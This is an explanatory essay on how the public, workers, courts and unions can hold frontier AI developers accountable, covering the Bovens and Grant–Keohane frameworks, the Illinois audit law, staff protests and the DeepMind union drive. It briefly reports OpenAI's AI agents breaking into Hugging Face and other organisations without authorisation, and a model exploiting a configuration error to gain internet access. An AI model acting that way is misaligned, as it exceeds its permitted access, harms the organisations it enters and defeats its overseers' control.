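# Democratic accountability of frontier AI developers: workers, the public and institutions

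## What would it mean for an AI company to answer to the public?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). People inside these companies decide what to train, when to release a model, whom to sell it to and how fast to develop the next one. Their decisions affect outsiders, including workers whose tasks a model can do, people who live beside a new data centre, and organisations whose networks an AI agent has entered without permission. Few of these outsiders have any say in the decisions. Democratic accountability concerns whether they can nonetheless make a developer explain its decisions and change them.

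### An obligation to explain, with consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, is the usual starting point for defining accountability. Bovens was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of an "accountability deficit" without agreeing on what was missing. He wrote that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he defined it narrowly. An actor is accountable to a forum if it is obliged to explain and defend what it has done, the forum can question it and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

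An actor that may give whatever account it likes, or none, falls outside the definition because it has no obligation. Bovens agrees with the scholars who consider consequences essential, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever uses, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, from fines and criminal penalties to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency, but parliament can read the ombudsman's report and put pressure on the minister. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability, which lies between vertical accountability, where the forum has formal power over the actor, and horizontal accountability, where the actor gives an account voluntarily or from a sense of moral duty.

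Transparency alone does not meet the definition of accountability, since a company can publish a long safety report that nobody is in a position to question. Consultation does not meet it either, because it happens before a decision and gives the people consulted no power to judge the decision afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, because an order or a subsidy can steer a company without requiring it to justify its actions.

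Bovens had public bodies in mind, which matters when the actor is a private company. In a democracy, voters delegate power to a parliament, parliament to ministers and ministers to officials, and each answers to whoever delegated power to it. No such chain connects voters to OpenAI or Meta. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the American political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane offer a way round this difficulty by distinguishing two models of who may hold the powerful to account: those who entrusted them with power (the delegation model) or those affected by their actions (the participation model). No representative body gave multinational companies their power, so an observer who considers only delegation will overlook their lack of accountability.

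The participation model also has a weakness, because "affected" covers too many people. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, affects everyone who buys petrol, but few would say that every motorist deserves a seat at its meetings. Within a country, the law defines who belongs to the public. Grant and Keohane argue that no comparable public exists across borders. This problem applies to AI developers because they sell internationally.

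### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identified seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. Their examples come mostly from bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations, but each mechanism has a counterpart in AI.

| Mechanism | Who holds the company or its managers to account | Cost they can impose | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within the organisation | Lost career prospects | A chief executive removes a research head who skipped a safety test |
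| Supervisory | An outside organisation with authority over this one | Limits on action, loss of office | A state attorney general sets conditions on a developer's restructuring |
| Fiscal | Funders | A smaller budget | A government department stops paying for a model that it commissioned |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from narrower powers to criminal penalties | A judge orders a developer to compensate someone whom a chatbot harmed |
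| Market | Investors and consumers | Dearer capital, lost sales | Business customers move to a rival's model |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Lost cooperation and support | Outside safety evaluators publish flaws that they found in a developer's systems |
| Public reputational | Peers and the public at large | Lost prestige | Newspapers report that a company's AI agents broke into another firm's network |

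The hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal mechanisms rest mainly on delegation, and the other three on participation. Grant and Keohane warn against applying these categories too rigidly, since legal accountability also involves participation when citizens can sue powerful bodies. They found that market and reputational pressure are the main mechanisms for companies that operate internationally, and that both are stronger against consumer brands than against firms the public hardly knows. By that reasoning, a scandal would hurt the maker of ChatGPT more than a developer that sells mostly to other businesses. *Complex accountability and power in global governance* (Keohane, 2008) applies the seven mechanisms to multinational corporations and advises firms to build institutional links with advocacy groups so that they learn of demands early enough to respond.

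Shareholders have power over management, but Grant and Keohane do not accept them as a substitute for outside accountability. Shareholders share an interest in profit, so there is little reason to expect them to object when the company gains at outsiders' expense. Grant and Keohane leave elections off their list of accountability mechanisms because no global institution faces an electorate. Elections matter more within a country, where voters can replace the legislators who write the rules for an AI company, though they cannot dismiss its head.

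### Constraint, accountability and democratic accountability

Accountability implies a standard that both sides recognise, and much of what limits an AI company involves no such standard. A backlog at a chip supplier or a shortage of electricity can slow a developer down, but the developer doesn't owe its suppliers an explanation. Grant and Keohane give the example of nineteenth-century states that bargained over tariffs. Each state limited what the others could get, but none was accountable to another because none had taken on a prior obligation. Saying that anyone who suffers a setback has been "held accountable" leaves out the shared standard.

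Accountability need not be democratic. An earlier paper by Keohane, *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, lists eight accountability mechanisms that all exist in democratic societies, and adds that not all of them are democratic in themselves. Critics call the World Bank unaccountable, for example, yet member governments supervise it closely, and senior officials who badly antagonise the United States government lose their jobs. The critics' objection is that the Bank is not accountable to the poor people its loans affect. Similarly, an AI company can report scrupulously to its investors without being accountable to the people its products affect.

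Outsiders who press a company on the public's behalf raise the same problem. In 1995 the environmental group Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. It alleged the installation held 5,000 tons of oil, and later had to admit it had greatly overestimated the amount. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation, but few such groups have clear procedures for answering to anyone beyond their donors and members. Bovens considers an arrangement democratic to the degree that it lets bodies with a democratic mandate monitor those in power and induce them to change their behaviour.

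The Stockholm political scientists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that AI companies cannot themselves supply the democratic element in AI governance. They start from the ideal that people affected by a decision should have an equal say in it, directly or through others. AI companies have epistemic authority, meaning that others trust them to judge what counts as knowledge about AI, and market authority, which comes from their economic weight. Neither makes a company what they call a democratic agent, one that decides on behalf of others because those others authorised it. Citizens of the European Union give such authorisation directly when they elect the European Parliament, and indirectly when their governments appoint members of the European Commission, but nobody has given it to a tech company. Even a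 company that faithfully represented citizens' concerns in an international negotiation would not qualify, because its authority would still not come from their authorisation.

A company can at most be an "agent of democracy", strengthening values such as transparency, inclusion and accountability in its own decisions. Erman and Furendal accept this role only if the company's commitment is more than a show of ethics to win consumers' trust. They are more hopeful about organisations whose authority is moral. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor compliance with humanitarian law, and states could one day give civil society groups a comparable role in AI.

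Erman and Furendal accept that rules may work better when companies that understand the technology help make them, but deny that this makes the rules more democratic. They argue that judging governance by its results treats its goals as already settled, when the dispute is partly over who sets them. Their argument concerns the making of global rules, and does not show that a private company needs a public mandate for each product. Nobody expects a carmaker to have one, but it must follow safety laws passed by elected representatives. An AI developer could answer to the public in the same indirect way, through a forum that, unlike the company, has a public mandate.

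### A four-part test

These distinctions yield four questions about anyone who tries to hold an AI developer to account, whether a union, a court, an investor or an electorate:

1. Information: does it know, or can it find out, what the company has done and why?
2. Standing: does it have a recognised right to demand an answer?
3. Sanction: can it impose a cost that hurts the company, or get someone else to impose one?
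4. Public answerability: does it answer to the public for the way it uses this power?

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires information, standing and a sanction. Without them, a company may face pressure but is not accountable. Whether the accountability is democratic depends on whether the company answers to the public. These conditions are often matters of degree, especially sanctions, since a fine that would ruin a small firm may barely affect a large one.

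To hold an AI company to account, the public first needs information, which it often lacks. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, points out that a forum can often learn the details only if the party it wants to judge cooperates. Other industries have overcome this problem. Makers of wireless equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers would not buy a device that works with only some of their others, and carmakers submit to vehicle inspections because the law requires them. Kun judged that neither the market nor the law was yet strong enough to reliably secure such cooperation from AI developers. Outsiders may therefore depend heavily on a developer to tell them what its systems have done. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by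 its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Some of this ignorance serves the companies. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, identifies commercial secrecy as one cause of opacity. It also cites earlier research on organisations that strategically exploit the absence of accountability. This evidence shows what scholars and practitioners believe, but it doesn't measure how much companies hide. The paper's larger thesis, that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries, fits frontier developers less well because it applies where no party capable of answering can be found. The paper's illustration is an open-source AI agent whose operator could not be identified. OpenAI and Google have directors, assets and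 addresses, and a legislature can order them to hand over information they would rather withhold.

Companies can resist even then. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people challenged the makers, users or regulators of AI systems. Those challenged denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the challenge, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or made small concessions and delayed. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, prominent cases, so their work shows the range of tactics but not how common each one is. In one case, European regulators had the standing to fine Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, under data-protection law, but the sanction was not effective. The company had no establishment or assets in the European Union and did not comply.

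### A pause and an audit

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This form of training uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour. The company set the scope of the pause itself, and its *Pacing our model development* explained that the pause did not cover all research, training or products. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

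Both pauses do poorly on the test. OpenAI held the information and chose what to publish. The Straits Times reported that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, but had not verified the patches OpenAI said it had made to those affecting its production safeguards. The pauses do even worse on standing. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development whenever it finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but the promise gives no outsider a right to insist on a pause or to object to its end. If the company had restarted too soon, the most immediate consequence would have been damage to its reputation. The managers who made the decision have no public mandate.

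An audit under a new Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, does better. From 2028 at the earliest, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with the law (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor is to receive all materials reasonably necessary, including, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, unredacted versions of documents the public sees only in part. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general can obtain the audit report on request, while the public gets a "high-level summary" (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). So there is a forum with information and a right to ask for more. The auditor cannot fine anyone, but the attorney general can pursue violations, which makes this a case of Bovens's diagonal accountability. Illinois voters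 elect the attorney general, so the arrangement also meets the test of public answerability, at least in Illinois, though users in India or Brazil have no vote there.

The penalties are the weak part. They run up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that, and only the attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit duty covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of any covered developer's yearly revenue. An audit by itself also won't stop a training run, as OpenAI's pauses did. Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has met its duties under the law, and a central duty is to adopt and publish a safety framework that the developer writes itself. The company still largely decides what to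 train and how fast to go.

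## What have AI company employees won by acting together?

A developer cannot train a model without its researchers and engineers, who see far more of the company's work than an outside auditor does and are often hard to replace. Since 2018 they have used this leverage to oppose military contracts, change how harassment complaints are handled, bring back a dismissed chief executive and ask the US government to prepare for a slowdown in AI development. They won several of the early disputes. The best-known concession they gained, Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, lasted less than seven years, and since 2024 staff have lost the main disputes over which governments their companies work for.

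### Where the leverage comes from

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, advised AI researchers who disliked a company's conduct to "vote with their feet", because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". That shortage is central to Belfield's explanation of recent staff victories in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Belfield took the definition of bargaining power from labour economics: the ability to impose costs on the other side if there is no agreement, and to avoid or absorb one's own.

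The argument that AI researchers have bargaining power rests on three points. First, few people have their skills. Estimates of the talent pool at the time ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and a doctorate in machine learning takes four years in Britain and six in the United States, so a company that loses a team cannot quickly recruit another. Second, employees lose little by quitting because rivals will hire them, and rivals then paid even specialists with little or no industry experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Third, departures soon damage the product. A car factory can build up stock before a strike, but an online service needs constant maintenance, and a skeleton crew cannot keep a research programme going. Bad publicity adds to the harm, more so for a company that depends on consumers, such as Google, than for one with a few large clients, such as the data-analysis firm Palantir.

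Managers have reason to give in when they expect departures and bad publicity to hurt them more than the concession would. A petition affects that decision only if managers believe some signers will act on it. Belfield had some evidence that they might. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought could harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all tech workers.

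Belfield also saw weaknesses. Few tech employees belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements restrained many of them even after they left. Universities were training more researchers. Companies might also shift from research to routine implementation, which needs less skill. A larger workforce might agree on less.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, gives a political reason to look at the same researchers and engineers, setting aside the people who label data and moderate content. Reis argues that governments often prefer to rely on powerful companies than to restrain them, because those companies add to national power, and so regulation needs support from pressure inside the firms. This is a position paper with no new data on whether such pressure works, and it acknowledges signs that staff now resist military work less than they did. Its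 premise also suggests that if a government wants the technology for itself, staff who object will face opposition from the state as well as their managers. Belfield had been more hopeful, treating employees as a third party whose consent the military needed in addition to management's.

### Google in 2018

Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's involvement became public in March 2018. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), workers leaked information to the media, then signed an open letter against the project after the news reports. Belfield counts 3,000 signers in April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that roughly 4,000 eventually signed and that several employees resigned.

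In June Google announced it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that included commitments not to develop weapons or surveillance technology. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. The commitments were still in place a year later. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, so the staff had changed what Google did but did not keep the technology from the military.

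In August of that year, employees learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and opposed it in another open letter. Google later cancelled the project. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment. They organised the walkout within seven days of a *New York Times* story about a cover-up, according to a history in the magazine Logic. Belfield credits the walkout with contributing to the end of forced arbitration, the rule that staff must settle disputes privately instead of in court. The change covered full-time workers, although contractors had also walked out.

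Employees at other companies won less. In June 2018 staff at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce wrote open letters about their employers' work for US immigration agencies, but Belfield does not count the letters among the clear successes. Even at Google, two organisers writing anonymously about Dragonfly called the constant need to fight the latest bad project "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The blog post explaining the change, co-written by Hassabis, cited global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision, but the pledge was only company policy, so neither they nor the staff had any right to hold Google to it. By December the Pentagon had made a platform running on Google's Gemini chatbot available to all defence personnel.

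### OpenAI's staff bring back their chief executive

Employees won their most complete victory in a dispute over OpenAI's leadership, not over military work. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and had a mission to benefit humanity. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit in protest. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. Altman was back within a week. A year later he still ran the company, and only one of the four directors who had voted him out, Adam D'Angelo, remained on the board.

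All three steps of the scarcity argument held unusually well here. Nearly the whole workforce had signed, a rich company had promised to employ them, and OpenAI would have had almost nobody left to develop its models. The letter also named where they would go, which made it far more threatening than a petition that only registers disagreement. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, though, and many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

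The employees won, but this was a poor example of accountability to the public. Only the board had formal authority to judge the chief executive on behalf of the nonprofit's mission, and the staff overturned its decision. The board may have judged badly, and it explained itself poorly. But the employees had no public mandate either, and a workforce can use its leverage to protect its managers from scrutiny as well as to restrain them.

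### Project Nimbus and the firings

Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel under a contract called Project Nimbus. According to Reis, workers at both companies published an anonymous letter urging their employers to cancel it because they feared Israel would use the services against Palestinians. In April 2024, Google employees staged sit-ins at offices in New York and California. Google called the police and began dismissing people. Organisers put the total at 50, according to a CNN report cited in *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025). The contract remained in place, and in October 2026 *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) described it as still providing AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

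Employers had learned from 2018. Abdalla writes in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that worker successes have become "increasingly infrequent", partly because companies retaliate more and partly because they sign contracts with clauses that prevent cancellation under pressure from staff. Dismissals make it riskier to join a protest, and the clauses make it harder for a company to give in, since it would have to break a contract with a customer. Neither tactic depends on there being more researchers to hire, so staff can lose leverage even while their skills remain scarce.

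### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own companies' leaders to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. More than 100 Google AI employees sent similar demands to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder, which cited the *New York Times*.

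The signers recognized that each company has a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms first if it fears that a rival will accept them. They wrote that the tactic of exploiting this fear "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But the letter could only show where employees stood, and executives made the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected. When Anthropic went to court, employees of rival companies, acting in a personal capacity, signed a brief supporting it.

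In April, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) quotes them as saying that harmful uses could occur on classified systems without their knowing or being able to stop them. IBTimes UK reports that hours later Google signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

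The reported terms bar autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, which is close to what the February signers wanted. But the terms also deny Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations, so the company cannot insist on its own reading of the limits. Whether the protests influenced the wording is unknown.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who tried to prevent the deal, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in. He drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, but says nobody evaluated it. He also made his case over lunch to Dean, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. This is one participant's account, but it suggests that sympathy near the top of the company was not enough to stop the deal.

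Some of the opponents then left. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the contracts in June. Sofia Liguori, the engineer in Biddle's article, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the deal, and resigned in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had recently quit DeepMind or were about to, and that some DeepMind staff in London sought union recognition. Employees resigned one at a time over several months, so Google, unlike OpenAI in 2023, never faced losing a whole team at once.

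Google gave way over Maven but not over the 2026 agreement. Fewer people signed the second time, but other differences probably mattered more. Maven needed engineers to work on analysing drone footage, whereas the 2026 agreement gave the Pentagon access to models that Google's staff had already built, so refusing to work on it would have withheld much less. The Pentagon also had alternatives, since Google was one of eight companies it named on 1 May in agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). And Google had just seen the government designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing. The evidence does not show which of these mattered most, but together they weaken Belfield's idea that the military needs employees' consent.

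### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter about AI risk. In a passage quoted by The Hill, they argued that without effective government oversight, employees of AI companies were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid risk-related criticism. Two years later, more than a thousand people, including several chief scientists, signed a letter on a similar subject.

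That letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The letter warned that automating AI research could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It added that society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Its only request was that the US government support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that nobody was asking a company to slow down at that moment.

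The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signers were anonymous, even though several of their most senior colleagues had signed openly. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

These numbers are a modest share of all staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask that divided early signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. The result was 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI, 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind, and about 4 per cent across these companies. LinkedIn totals are rough and include people in sales and administration, so the proportion among researchers was probably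 higher.

The signers' seniority was more remarkable. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the request as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

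"Pacing the Frontier" had so much support from management that it is hard to classify as employees pressing their employer. The signers didn't threaten to leave or ask their own managers for anything, such as a promise to stop at a stated level of risk. There is a serious argument for going to the government instead. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, and several signers worried that an agreement among competitors would conflict with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between them. On this view, only a government can bind every company to the same rules. But this argument doesn't rule out smaller steps by single companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved, and OpenAI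 paused some of its own training the following month.

The letter's careful wording brought together people who disagreed about much else. Liguori signed, and so did Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind scientist who had said he was "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon deal. One Anthropic employee wanted binding regulation immediately, while a signer at OpenAI said he was firmly opposed to regulatory capture and wary of how any government might use the technology. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, complained that the text was "softpedaling" and that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of ordinary security problems. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it worthwhile, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signers. The letter gave legislators public evidence that people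 inside the companies were worried, which outsiders could not have supplied, but it did not show that staff could make a company slow down.

### Which demands succeeded

| Action | Demand | Who joined | Employer's response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | Leave a Pentagon drone-footage project | 3,000 to 4,000 Google staff | Let the contract lapse and pledged not to build weapons | Pledge in place a year later; Google removed it in February 2025 |
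| Dragonfly letter, 2018 | Drop a censored search engine for China | Google staff | Cancelled the project | Still cancelled a year later |
| Google walkout, 2018 | Act on sexual harassment | 20,000 employees and contractors | Ended forced arbitration for full-time staff | Change still in force a year later |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Reinstated him; most directors left | Altman still in charge a year later |
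| Nimbus protests, 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Staff at two Google sites; organisers counted 50 firings | Dismissed protesters | Contract still running in October 2026 |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Over 450 Google and OpenAI staff | Both companies signed Pentagon deals | Google's deal in force in October 2026, with limits it cannot enforce by veto |
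| Google letter, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Over 600 Google staff | Signed within hours | Deal in force in October 2026, after several resignations |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for tools to pace AI | 1,134 at launch, later 1,324 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | The request put no duty on employers |

Employees did best when they asked for one specific thing that management could do quickly, such as letting a contract expire, changing a personnel rule or reinstating a chief executive. A broad demand about how a customer may use a model is harder to win, and harder to check afterwards if the customer's work is secret. The number of employees who took part explains little by itself, since about 700 were enough at OpenAI because they were nearly the entire company and could leave for jobs elsewhere, while 600 at Google were a small minority opposing a deal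 that other suppliers were ready to take.

Who the customer was also mattered. Google staff stopped a military project in 2018, when the company still had little defence business to protect, but employees lost every later dispute in the table over work for armed forces. This fits both Reis's premise that states and large technology companies have reasons to stay close and Abdalla's account of employers adapting, and there are too few cases to separate the two explanations. The table also covers only well-known cases. Small petitions that managers quietly granted or ignored rarely reach the newspapers, so it cannot show how often an ordinary petition succeeds.

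Whether a victory lasted depended partly on its form. Reinstating Altman changed who held power, and those who gained power had strong reasons to keep it. The weapons pledge was a statement of policy that Google's managers were free to withdraw. When they withdrew it in 2025, employees had no agreement to enforce. They could recover the pledge only by organising the whole campaign again, at a company that had since dismissed people for protesting.

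## Can a union bargain over what an AI company builds?

A union might get a firmer promise in a collective agreement than the weapons pledge that Google withdrew in 2025. In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London set out to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI developer, mainly because they objected to military use of their work. British and American law can both force an employer to negotiate with a union over pay and working conditions, but not over its choice of customers, which is what the London staff most want to change.

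### The DeepMind union drive

The drive began when Google dropped the pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED magazine. One employee, quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), said management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each. In early May, days after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. Nolan explains in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) that only CWU members took part and that the result does not show how many staff had joined the union, so the several headlines announcing that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise were wrong.

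The CWU then asked Google to recognise it jointly with Unite, one of Britain's largest unions. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists what the staff wanted: an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, the return of the old pledge, an independent ethics oversight body, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Some were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini. The formal request was much narrower and sought bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*.

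Google refused union recognition on 19 May but offered to meet through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service. Muvija M (2026) reports in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* that the two sides then had 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union (CWU) welcomed the offer and said it expected a staff ballot within months. By November, John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, was complaining that management had left the talks to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesman replied that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes in Great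 Britain.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, WIRED, which saw the application, put the group at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200, but it uses the same figure for the whole London office. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of the group in the application, though the Committee may still define the group differently.

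In mid-November the Committee had not yet ruled on the unions' application, which asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Some accounts mistook that request for a finding. On 1 December Steinhorn said the vote was coming "soon" but gave no date, so the drive had no result by then. The organisers she interviewed found management "timid" about opposing them, perhaps because of bad publicity after Sofia Liguori resigned.

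The two unions had already campaigned for recognition across Google's UK workforce, prompted by the 2023 layoffs and complaints about pay and grievance procedures, as Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* explains. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns their application over Google UK, but Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports that another union, Prospect, has since gained the right to speak to Google's UK staff, under an agreement made in November, days after new rules on workplace access took effect. Prospect can now recruit there, but Google has no duty to negotiate with it.

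### How a union wins recognition in Britain

The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 sets out the statutory procedure for recognition. If an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union must show the Central Arbitration Committee that at least 10 per cent of the bargaining unit, the group it wants to represent, are members. Until the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the requirement, the union also had to show that a majority would probably favour recognition, which is why Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* collected signatures. Most applications pass this stage, according to the Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

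The two sides then try to agree on the bargaining unit, and the Committee decides if they cannot. The choice of unit can decide the outcome, because a unit of only researchers might vote differently from one that includes sales staff. A secret ballot normally follows unless most of the unit already belongs to the union.

The 2025 Act also lowered the threshold for winning a ballot. A union used to need a majority of the votes cast and yes votes from at least 40 per cent of everyone in the unit. Since April 2026 a majority of the votes has been enough. If 1,200 DeepMind staff were eligible, 500 voted and 260 said yes, the unions would win with 52 per cent. Under the old rule they would have lost, because they would have needed yes votes from 480 of the 1,200 eligible staff, including the 700 who didn't vote.

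The organisers told Steinhorn that they hoped more than half the staff would vote, and that most of those voters would be in favour. In a unit of 1,200, that could mean as few as 301 yes votes, which would also have failed before the change. A narrow win on a low turnout would still leave the unions in a weak bargaining position, since Google could point out that most of its staff had not asked for them.

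The easier threshold does not help a union that most voters reject. The CWU lost a ballot at an Apple shop in Cambridge by 71 votes to 17, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). In November 2026 staff at the British offices of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted 1,163 to 381 against recognition on a turnout of over 93 per cent, according to Engadget's *Workers at GTA 6 studio Rockstar Games vote overwhelmingly against union recognition*. Neither dispute concerned military work, so the results are poor predictors of how DeepMind staff would vote, but they are good reasons to be cautious about a 98 per cent vote among people who had already joined the union.

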